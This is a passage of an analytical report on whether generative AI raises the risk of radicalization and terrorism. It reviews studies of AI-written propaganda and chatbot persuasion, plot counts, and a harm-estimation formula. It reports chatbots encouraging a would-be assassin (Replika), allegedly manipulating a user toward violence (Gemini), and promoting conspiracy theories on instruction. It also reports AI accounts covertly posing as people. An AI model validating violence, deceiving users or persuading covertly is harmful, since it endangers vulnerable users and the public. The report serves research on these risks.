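An anonymous text also gives readers no assurance that the police will not intervene. A government or militia could use AI to write its broadcasts, but listeners would obey because of who was speaking. A message tailored to one reader does not show him that his neighbors have received the same call, and it does not help him find an accomplice in his own city, as VK could.

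Persuasion might still work without any of this. The closest evidence is the finding from Russia that VK also increased ethnic hate crimes by single attackers in nationalist cities. Bursztyn and colleagues take this to suggest that coordination was not the only mechanism, though they note that people acting alone may also have learned online about opportunities to attack. Even if persuasion explains the increase, the persuasion took place on a network where users had contact with other people.

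## Propaganda written by AI

Since 2020, researchers have tested AI-written propaganda directly, but they have rarely measured its effect on support for violence. The fear is that generative models "can create the content that radicalises," as a University of Copenhagen (2026) article about its researchers' work put it. An overview in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism center at the US Military Academy, covers what terrorists can do with generative AI "that they could not do yesterday." For propaganda, it mostly describes changes in production, with terrorists able to make more material faster, in new formats, and target it more efficiently.

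If a model writes a paragraph in the style of *Dabiq*, a specialist may be unable to tell it from the real thing, and an ordinary reader may find it credible, come to agree with it, and eventually act on it. These four outcomes can occur separately, though they are easy to conflate. For example, a perfect imitation of a dull sermon would fool the specialist without interesting other readers, and a cartoon can persuade people even if nobody mistakes it for a photograph.

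### Fooling the experts

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) describes the earliest test, in which only the researchers read the model's output. Their research center had needed 10 to 12 hours of training to make GPT-2 imitate the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters. Its successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI had just developed, needed only a short prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-3 about the QAnon conspiracy theory, it gave neutral and mostly accurate answers. After they showed it three conspiratorial answers as examples, it replied like a believer. It also continued threads from a neo-Nazi forum and wrote antisemitic comments in Russian.

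McGuffie and Newhouse took four features of radicalizing material from earlier research, such as a strong group identity and the appearance of a large movement, and looked for them in GPT-3's output. They used the first or second result from each prompt, which limited cherry-picking. But they compared GPT-3 with GPT-2 rather than with human propagandists, and they judged the text themselves. They titled their findings "Output Reveals Radicalization Efficacy," although the output alone cannot show how a text affects its readers. They seem to have recognized this, because they recommended a survey on whether people would believe such text and whether it would work.

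Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, asked three newer models to write propaganda on 1,000 topics and scored the articles with a classifier trained on labeled news stories. The classifier labeled 99 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77 percent of those by Llama 3.1. The study is about rhetorical techniques such as name-calling and appeals to fear, and does not measure whether the articles persuaded anyone.

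In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, Baele, Naserian and Katz (2025) trained GPT-3 further on real extremist writing to imitate paragraphs from Islamic State magazines and posts from forums of incels, men who blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. They then asked academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of this kind of language to judge the AI-written text.

In the first task, the specialists judged whether each text came from the group in question, without knowing that a model had written some of them. They attributed fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group in 87 percent of their judgments and genuine ones in 86 percent, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide to the project from CREST, a British research center. In the second task, the researchers warned them about the AI-written texts. The specialists then did only slightly better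 than chance and had little confidence in their answers.

These results show that the model imitated Islamic State propaganda very well, but the test did not measure whether the paragraphs would appeal to a potential recruit. A genuine Islamic State paragraph that persuades nobody would still pass. The imitation also took human work, because much of the model's output was junk and someone who knew the jargon had to make small corrections to most of the rest. Longer texts needed more correction than short ones.

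Current models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are far more capable than GPT-3 and GPT-4, so they probably need less of this help. But a better model could hardly improve on the main result, because the fakes already passed as real as often as the real paragraphs did.

### Changing opinions

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured whether readers agreed with what they read. The study started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic. Its prompt contained a sentence or two from the original article to set the topic and three unrelated propaganda articles to set the style.

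In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read articles on two of six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claim of each, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. As a baseline, they also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading about them.

| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
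| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts and only the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

The original propaganda beat the unedited GPT-3 articles by 3.9 percentage points. Once a person had removed the two failures or improved the prompts, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

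The comparison in the last row, where AI appears to do better than human propagandists, is tilted in AI's favor. The researchers used the respondents' own answers to pick the best of three AI articles on each topic, and a propagandist would not have those answers without running a similar test. Picking the highest of three scores also favors articles that scored well by luck, and the human propaganda was not selected this way.

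In this experiment, 47.4 percent of respondents agreed with the original articles' claims, but 38.7 percent found the articles trustworthy. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on trust and slightly worse on agreement, so a study that measured only credibility would have ranked them differently from one that measured persuasion.

The effects were large. If opinions follow a bell curve, a rise from 24.4 to 43.5 percent is a shift of about 0.53 standard deviations, more than six times the 0.08 that Wolfowicz and colleagues found for the link between media exposure and radical attitudes. The subject matter probably explains much of the difference. Few Americans will have had a firm view on medical supplies in Syria, so an article could give them one, but most people have already decided what they think about killing for a cause. The respondents also answered right after reading,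 so the experiment did not measure how long they kept their new opinions.

### Arguments for fighting and dying

The preprint *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings* reports two studies of American Democrats and Republicans, with 917 participants in total. These studies come closer to the central worry because they measure support for violence. They concern sacred values, which are beliefs that a person treats as absolute moral duties. For example, someone who holds gun rights sacred would not give them up in exchange for lower taxes.

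The researchers first found, in correlational data, that moral concerns about welfare, rights and fairness predicted whether people held a political position as sacred and helped to explain extreme attitudes in its defense. They also had a language model write short arguments that appealed to these concerns. The arguments made people more likely to see an issue as an absolute duty, more willing to fight and die for it, and more inclined to say violence in its defense was justified.

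In what appears to be the later version, with 951 participants, Hendricks and colleagues attribute the effect of the arguments to appeals to individual rights and fairness, and no longer mention welfare as a cause. They also report that the change in sacred values explains only part of the increase in support for violence. Another part might come, for instance, from anger at the unfairness the arguments describe.

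These results are more relevant to radicalization than agreement with a claim about a border wall, but they are hard to turn into an estimate of harm. The abstracts of both versions report that support for violence rose, but they don't give the size of the increase, the scales used to measure it or how long it lasted. They also don't describe the comparison group or mention human-written arguments.

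The lack of a comparison with human-written text is the most serious gap for judging what AI adds. Political writing often appeals to rights and fairness, and a campaign leaflet or newspaper column that did so might have the same effect. If so, the experiment is evidence about moral arguments in general, and the model was just a convenient way to write them. The interpretation also depends on what the comparison group read. If its members read nothing, almost any argument for the position might have produced a difference in scores. If they read an AI-written argument without the moral appeal, the difference would be due to the appeal.

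The questions may also mean different things to different people. Researchers have asked committed militants how willing they are to fight and die. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* studied supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona. They showed less activity in brain regions linked to weighing costs and consequences when rating their willingness to fight for sacred values than when rating it for other values. An American voter who gives a higher answer after reading a paragraph may only mean that the issue is important. Neither abstract reports any measure of what participants did afterward.

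### A Russian-linked site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines how propagandists use AI in practice, which experiments cannot show. The study was possible because DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian influence operation, switched to AI partway through. Until September 20, 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit, an American site, and the Russian state channel RT. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators gave this away by publishing some of the model's notes, including reminders that an article favored Republicans or took a cynical tone toward NATO.

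The team collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as the baseline. Daily output in the AI period was still 2.4 times as high. The range of topics also widened. Entropy, a measure of how evenly an article's content is spread over different topics, rose about 55 percent on average, from 0.29 to 0.45. Coverage of guns and crime increased even after the researchers adjusted for articles on the wars in Ukraine and Israel. They could not tell whether the operators intended the new mix of topics, and other changes they could not observe may have contributed to the higher output.

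The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People had written the older articles for established partisan outlets, so the AI versions matched writers who already knew how to appeal to a partisan audience. However, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two sets were equally persuasive, and twenty articles on one war are a narrow test. In Dolan (2025), *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, Wack says the results apply only to this campaign, though he suspects they understate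 what AI can do for propagandists.

DC Weekly's best-known success came from a single story rather than from the volume of its articles. The site helped spread the false claim that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the claim on social media. Wack and colleagues think most of the site's articles served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper when it published a carefully invented story like this one. The AI may therefore have helped the operation even if hardly anyone read the articles it wrote.

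### What cheaper propaganda changes

Both teams found that AI-written articles persuade people about as well as human propaganda does. By itself, this is evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, because a reader who gets the AI version instead of the human one is no more persuaded.

AI could substantially reduce the labor a terrorist group needs to produce propaganda. Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, cite the researcher Miron Lakomy, who considers the shortage of skilled media staff one of the main bottlenecks in terrorist propaganda. They argue that one person with AI can now produce a magazine, including the pictures, in a day.

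Lower costs could still lead to more persuasion. Translation is the clearest way to reach new readers, because a group without a Swedish speaker can now publish in Swedish. Repetition might also make propaganda more persuasive. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen several times. A model can word the same message in hundreds of ways, so that readers don't recognize the copies. But the illusory truth effect is about whether a statement seems true, and it may not extend to whether killing seems justified.

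A large volume of AI-written posts could also make a movement look bigger than it is. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a racist board on the forum 4chan and let a bot post its output there. Regular users could not understand why the board had suddenly become so popular. Baele and Brace take this as proof that the tactic is viable. McGuffie and Newhouse had suggested that this illusion might attract new members, which is plausible given how much recruits seem to value company. But Kilcher's experiment showed only that the bot could confuse people who already used the board.

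The volume of a propaganda campaign is a poor guide to its effect. At its height during the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, but researchers still disagree about what effect the posts had. If 40 people with AI could run the same campaign today, it would cost much less, but its effect would be just as uncertain.

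### Images, video and voices

Much of the evidence on images and video is about how widely they spread. Baele and Brace describe a campaign for Muhammad Qasim, an Islamist preacher whose supporters used cloned voices and deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) to make well-known imams appear to endorse him as the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam. The campaign's three most common hashtags had more than 540 million views on TikTok, which Baele and Brace call a "non-negligible" impact. But those views include repeat views and people who scrolled past or laughed, so the total doesn't measure how many people believed the endorsements.

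An experiment by Dobber and colleagues found that a deepfake of a politician telling a joke that insulted Jesus had negative effects on viewers. This is evidence that a fake video can influence political opinion, though the study was not about support for violence.

The timing of AI-made images often makes it hard to say what they caused. In December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that deepfakes spread rapidly right after the attack. The deepfakes cannot have caused the attack, but they could have increased hostility afterward. Far-right accounts also shared AI-made images during and after the Dublin riots of November 2023. Baele and Brace think these obviously artificial pictures were meant to raise morale and glamorize the destruction.

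A cloned voice could borrow the authority of someone the audience already trusts. CREST's guide reports that open-source models can copy a voice from fewer than a thousand five-second recordings. A fake sermon in the voice of a preacher such as Abdullah Azzam, whose video Roshonara Choudhry described to police, might have more influence than the same words from an unknown author, at least until listeners discovered that it was fake.

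### Why a movement may distrust machine-made material

Baele and Brace argue that extremists could be hurt if their use of AI is discovered. A preacher's influence depends on followers believing that he has studied the texts and means what he says. If they learn that a model wrote his rulings, he may lose his standing. Some Islamic scholars have also begun to issue opinions on which uses of AI are permissible, so a jihadist group could face religious objections as well as embarrassment.

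Even a group that cares little about religious or intellectual authority could suffer if it relied too heavily on AI, because followers might see the movement as hollow, with nobody behind the posts. Mass production can also lower quality because nobody checks each item, though Baele and Brace expect this problem to disappear as models improve.

They therefore predict that groups will use AI selectively. The Islamic State might use it for the social media accounts of unofficial supporters and for less important publications, while people continue to write its religious edicts and poetry. A group that is losing ground may take more risks.

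Extremists' distrust could make AI-written propaganda either less or more effective. McGuffie and Newhouse suggest that people who are deeply suspicious of outsiders may be harder to influence with synthetic text. They also warn that people who believe all mainstream media lie may have few trusted sources left, which would make them easier to influence with a flood of invented material.

Some young jihadist supporters do not seem to mind that their material is AI-generated. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, calls this trend "Slop Jihad." On TikTok, AI-made videos show Zahran Hashim, who led the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, working as a DJ, playing the piano and wishing Christians a happy Lent. There is little risk of the videos being exposed as fake, because nobody could mistake them for real recordings. The Islamic State itself appears willing to experiment with AI. Moustafa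 Ayad of ISD says its media have published guidelines on using the technology.

These videos weaken the argument about authenticity more for jokes and memes than for sermons. A religious ruling depends on its author's standing, but a teenager can find a video of a dead bomber at a piano funny no matter who made it. The people who share the video may also already be supporters.

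## Chatbots as companions and advisers

Most people who joined violent movements did so through someone they knew. This makes AI-written leaflets look less dangerous, but it is less reassuring about chatbots, which may do some of what a friend or recruiter does. A chatbot answers questions at any hour, may keep a record of earlier conversations, and is just as easy to use for people who have no radical friends. Most of the British offenders who radicalized online had talked there with people who shared their views, and a chatbot could now take the place of the other person in such conversations.

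### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models argued for an assigned position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent further than a 200-word message written by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. For both models, the conversation moved opinion roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale and the message roughly 7, a real but not overwhelming advantage. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

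The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling the models to draw people out about their own experiences, or to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than just telling them to be persuasive. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade by getting to know people, but the models had only a short profile of each person, while a companion app may have months of personal conversations. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. But that second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the method still relied on a leading company's technology.

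*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers. Compared with a chat about something else, a chat with the AI raised the amount people gave to charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while a chat with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

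Speed and volume seem to explain most of the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The human persuaders were all strangers to their audience, and the researchers warn that the AI may not outperform people whom the audience already knows and trusts. This limitation matters a lot for radicalization, because recruits mostly followed cousins and old friends rather than persuasive strangers.

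The effects also faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

In all these experiments, the researchers paid people to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some participants had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation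 moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The result is good evidence against the fear that a company or a hostile state could covertly persuade ordinary users while they ask about recipes and homework. It is weaker evidence about radicalization, because someone with a grievance may raise it with a chatbot far more often than most people raise economic policy. The covert chatbot also argued against its users' beliefs, whereas a chatbot may contribute to radicalization mainly by agreeing with them.

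### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracies

Conspiracy theories are closer to extremism than economic policy is, since many violent movements blame a hidden enemy for their followers' troubles. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

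| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points, so the developer's choices matter a great deal. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also reversed the damage in the short run, leaving people who had talked to GPT-4o believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers arranged that correction, and a user who seeks out a chatbot that confirms his suspicions is unlikely to ask for one.

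Conversation also reduced belief more than text did. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, a chat with an AI lowered belief in the person's own theory by about 7 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts did.

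The same ability that lets chatbots push some people toward extremism can pull others back, so an estimate of harm that counts only the first group will be too high. The net effect depends on how companies build their chatbots and which ones angry people choose.

### From opinions to violence

None of these experiments tried to make anyone more supportive of violence, for ethical reasons. The Kirk experiment measured support for political violence, and the conversations had no effect on it even though they changed what people believed about the killing. Support was close to the bottom of the scale, so it had little room to fall. The model had also argued about who was behind the killing, not about whether violence is right. The result shows that changing a related belief need not change support for violence, but the experiment did not test the effect of a chatbot that argued for violence.

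These experiments show that a chatbot can hold a person's attention and present a case better than most people can. But like the propaganda articles about foreign policy, they mostly concern subjects on which opinions are easier to change than views on killing, so their 10-point and 20-point shifts do not translate into similar shifts in those views.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI shifted opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

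That last result may matter more for terrorism than any of the figures on opinion. Only a small fraction of people who justify violence ever act, and radical friends seem to matter more for behavior than for belief. If a chatbot can also move people from sympathy to action, its greatest effect could be on committed extremists, and a survey of attitudes would not detect it. But signing a petition is quick and free, and the researchers say their findings may not hold for acts with higher stakes.

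Even minor social consequences seem to hold people back. After Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of people who said they would post in its favor rose by at most 9 percentage points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about a doubtful claim when their reputation is involved. Carrying out an attack has far more serious consequences for a person than publishing an embarrassing post.

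Some writers doubt that AI persuasion has much effect outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is a fair challenge to forecasts of mass persuasion, but it is little evidence against an effect on terrorism, because a chatbot could push five people in a large country toward violence without measurably changing polls or election results.

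### What a chatbot can supply in place of a friend

Friends and relatives supply recruits with trust, reinforcement, status, vetting, obligation and material support. A chatbot can supply some of these much better than the rest.

People trust chatbots for information, sometimes too much. In the conspiracy experiments, participants who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, although frequent users were harder to move. Participants whom the AI had misled trusted it more afterwards. People may trust chatbots partly because they assume a chatbot has no agenda. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a 2026 experiment on 60 British policy issues, showed some participants the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before the chat. This made the chatbot less persuasive on every issue, by at least 2 points.

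An AI account can also gain trust by posing as a person. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes messages from a covert experiment in which AI accounts joined debates on a public forum. Some of the accounts claimed professional expertise or described a personal trauma. A recruiter could run many such accounts at once, but an invented biography cannot replace the trust that comes from knowing someone for years.

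A chatbot comes closest to a friend's influence when it reinforces a user's views, and it may reinforce them more than a friend would because it is always available and can keep discussing the same subject. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) points out that a private exchange with a chatbot also excludes everyone who might object. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, and companion apps, which are designed to feel like relationships, may be worse. In ISD's scripted tests, mainstream companions were more likely than general-purpose chatbots to offer uncritical validation. A chatbot that disagreed with the user would have the opposite effect and be just as available.

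A chatbot can make a user feel important, but it cannot give him an audience or rank among other people, such as Denis Cuspert had among German Salafists. Its praise may still mean a lot to someone who gets none from anyone else, which is one reason to worry more about isolated users than about those with friends.

A chatbot can do almost no vetting. An armed group cannot rely on one to confirm that a stranger is not an informant, and a recruit cannot use one to check whether the man who offers to meet him at the border is genuine. A person who plans to act alone does not need this vetting. He might even be safer from the police talking to a chatbot than to people, who could be undercover agents, but the company that runs it may keep a record of everything he types.

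Whether a chatbot can create a sense of obligation is harder to judge. A chatbot can press people to follow through. In the petition experiments, two of the better strategies were to have people plan how they would act and to lead them from small commitments to larger ones. But a man whose brother is fighting in Syria feels he owes him something because the brother has taken a risk, and a chatbot takes none. A user who has fallen in love with a companion chatbot may still feel bound to it, but the experiments lasted only minutes, so they provide no evidence about such attachments.

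Material support mostly requires people. An AI agent that can operate a website might book a flight, but someone still has to pay for it, hide the traveler and meet him when he lands. A chatbot can instead offer information, which is a form of operational help.

These comparisons suggest that a chatbot is a poor substitute for the networks that took people to Syria. It is better at providing what a lone attacker at home mainly lacks, which is someone to agree with him and someone to answer his questions. Such attackers were a small minority of known terrorists before chatbots became common.

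### Chail and Gavalas

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on Replika. When he wrote that he was an assassin, the chatbot replied that it was impressed. It also encouraged him when he asked whether he could carry out his plan.

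The chatbot does not seem to have given Chail his motive. He wanted revenge for British troops' massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919, and he had already tried to join the armed forces to get close to the royal family. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 accepted that he had been psychotic. The app provided reinforcement from a companion he believed he would join after death. It is impossible to tell from the 5,000 messages whether he would have given up without it or gone to Windsor anyway. GNET quotes a later warning by Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic." Chail's case makes that plausible, though his companion was an ordinary commercial product not built for terrorism.

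A lawsuit in the United States alleges that a chatbot gave a user a motive for violence. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini for everyday tasks in August 2025, according to The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* (2026). His family alleges that the chatbot declared its love for him and persuaded him that federal agents were watching him to hide evidence of AI consciousness. They say it sent him to Miami International Airport in late September to destroy a truck and leave no witnesses. No truck appeared, and he killed himself soon afterward. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play.

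If Gavalas's family is right, he had no grievance and no violent plan before the conversations began, which would make this the clearest known case of a chatbot changing someone's motive. But these are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and Gavalas seems to have acted on a delusion about a robot rather than for a political cause. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can draw a vulnerable person into a dangerous fantasy than that it can convert someone to an extremist movement.

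### Plots with a chatbot in the file

Most known cases involve planning. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research center in The Hague, identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) analyzes twelve violent plots that had support from chatbots. The researchers deliberately set propaganda aside and looked for operational use, so all twelve are possible cases of operational help. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots change motives, because a plotter whom a chatbot had only persuaded would have been excluded.

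Reports of operational use can also reveal little about what the AI contributed. The analysis opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he used AI in the "potential planning" and that an extremist ideology motivated him. The allegations so far do not show whether the AI told him anything useful, and they give no reason to think that it was the source of the ideology.

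Tech Against Terrorism, a British organization that helps technology companies deal with terrorist material, keeps a longer list of more than 30 cases in which people used AI for operational help with a real plot or attack. They involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases also concern help with attacks, so the total does not measure radicalization.

McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports ICCT's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The group already existed and had a cause, so the chatbot is unlikely to have provided the motive. Whether it provided operational help depends on whether its answers were correct, whether the group used them, and whether the group could have found the same information elsewhere.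 ICCT also describes interviews in which Boko Haram militants in West Africa said they use chatbots a lot to improve their operations. This is stronger evidence of help because it comes from the users themselves, but they too had joined their group long before they used chatbots.

### Why the counts differ and what they leave out

The gap between twelve cases and more than 30 is mostly due to scope. ICCT covers two continents and the tracker covers the world, so only the tracker can include the New Delhi attack. The two may also differ on how much a chatbot must do for a case to count, and on whether an allegation is enough. Other databases use even looser criteria. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, treats a news article about many groups and individuals as one incident. The entry describes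 the role of AI as "pivotal," but an AI system generated that assessment from the article, and no investigator had tested it.

Even a complete count could not show that chatbots caused any of the attacks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Suppose 60 percent of young adults in a country do so, and police there arrest 50 young plotters in a year. If chatbots had no influence on terrorism, about 30 of the 50 would still be users, and some would have asked a chatbot questions they would once have typed into a search engine. The number of such cases will rise as more people use chatbots, even in a year when attacks fall, just as growing use made social media look like a cause of attacks a decade earlier.

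Deaths linked to AI are also hard to interpret. A tracker can reasonably list every death in an attack whose planners consulted a chatbot, but most or all of those people might have died even if the planners hadn't used one.

Case counts can also be too low. Some plotters delete their conversations or run a model on their own computer, and prosecutors may not mention a chatbot if they can convict without it. The counts also omit conversations that turned someone away from violence, because a person who drops a plan after talking to a chatbot never becomes a case.

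Researchers could learn more about individual cases from chat logs than they usually learn about a friendship. Nobody recorded what a recruiter said in a back room in Hamburg, but with a log researchers can see who first raised the idea of violence and how the plan changed after each reply. In Chail's case, evidence of earlier planning makes it unlikely that the app gave him the idea. Researchers can use a log to rule out some explanations in this way, but they cannot learn from it what the person would have done without the app.

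## Estimating the additional harm

Nobody can observe how many attacks Europe would have had last year if language models did not exist. Marginal harm is the difference between that missing world and the real one, so any estimate depends on assumptions about the missing one. Those assumptions are easier to criticize when an analyst sets them out one by one. For extremist content, a simple version is:

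Added attacks = [N × E(AI) + D × (E(AI) − E(human))] × passage × completion

N is the number of new exposures, meaning people who see AI-made material and would otherwise have seen no extremist content. D is the number of displaced exposures, meaning people who see AI-made material and would otherwise have seen human-made material. E is the rise, per exposure, in the share of viewers who intend violence. Passage is the share of people with violent intent who attempt an attack, and completion is the share of attempts that succeed.

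When AI material replaces other extremist material, it changes the harm only if it is more or less persuasive than what it replaced. The formula leaves out people who see AI material in addition to what they already watch. The extra effect on them is probably small, because someone who has already seen a lot of propaganda has little left to learn from another piece. For example, one more file would probably have made little difference to the British offender who had 17,779 files of ideological material on his computer.

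Analysts of other AI risks use similar formulas. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate the risk without AI, then estimates what AI adds. That order suits terrorism because even a large percentage increase in a very rare event adds few events.

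### Choosing the world without AI

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues offer a six-step framework for assessing added risk. They designed it for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and the existing defenses, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete.

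They reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the added risk from using open models to find software flaws to be low at the time, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk of sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without editing skills produce them, and victims had already suffered harm. Neither case is about radicalization, but together they show that the existence of an older tool does not by itself determine how much risk a new one adds.

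To apply the framework to extremist content, an analyst must first specify who is doing what to whom. A media team that publishes leaflets and a companion chatbot that agrees with a lonely user reach different audiences and have different effects per exposure, so a single figure for "AI radicalization" would blend two distinct threats.

The existing risk is the base rate. Ten European Union countries reported 45 terrorist attacks last year, about half of which failed or were foiled, according to *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026). Six people died, and police arrested 486 suspects. The EU has about 450 million people, so that is roughly one attack and 11 arrests for every 10 million. If AI raised the number of attacks by a tenth, the EU would have four or five more a year.

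In *In Their Eyes*, Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41 reports from security and intelligence services in 23 EU countries and found that the threat was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed." This is some evidence against a very large effect of AI. But most of the reports came out in 2025, so they mainly describe earlier events, and better policing could have hidden a modest increase.

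The base rate already reflects existing defenses, since it counts the attacks that happened despite the efforts of platforms, police and families. AI could weaken some of these defenses. For example, software that searches for copies of a known leaflet may miss a version that a model has reworded. Kapoor and colleagues also ask analysts to anticipate how defenders will adapt. AI can help defenders too, as it did when chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A company can cut off a user of its own chatbot, but nobody can cut off someone running a downloaded model at home.

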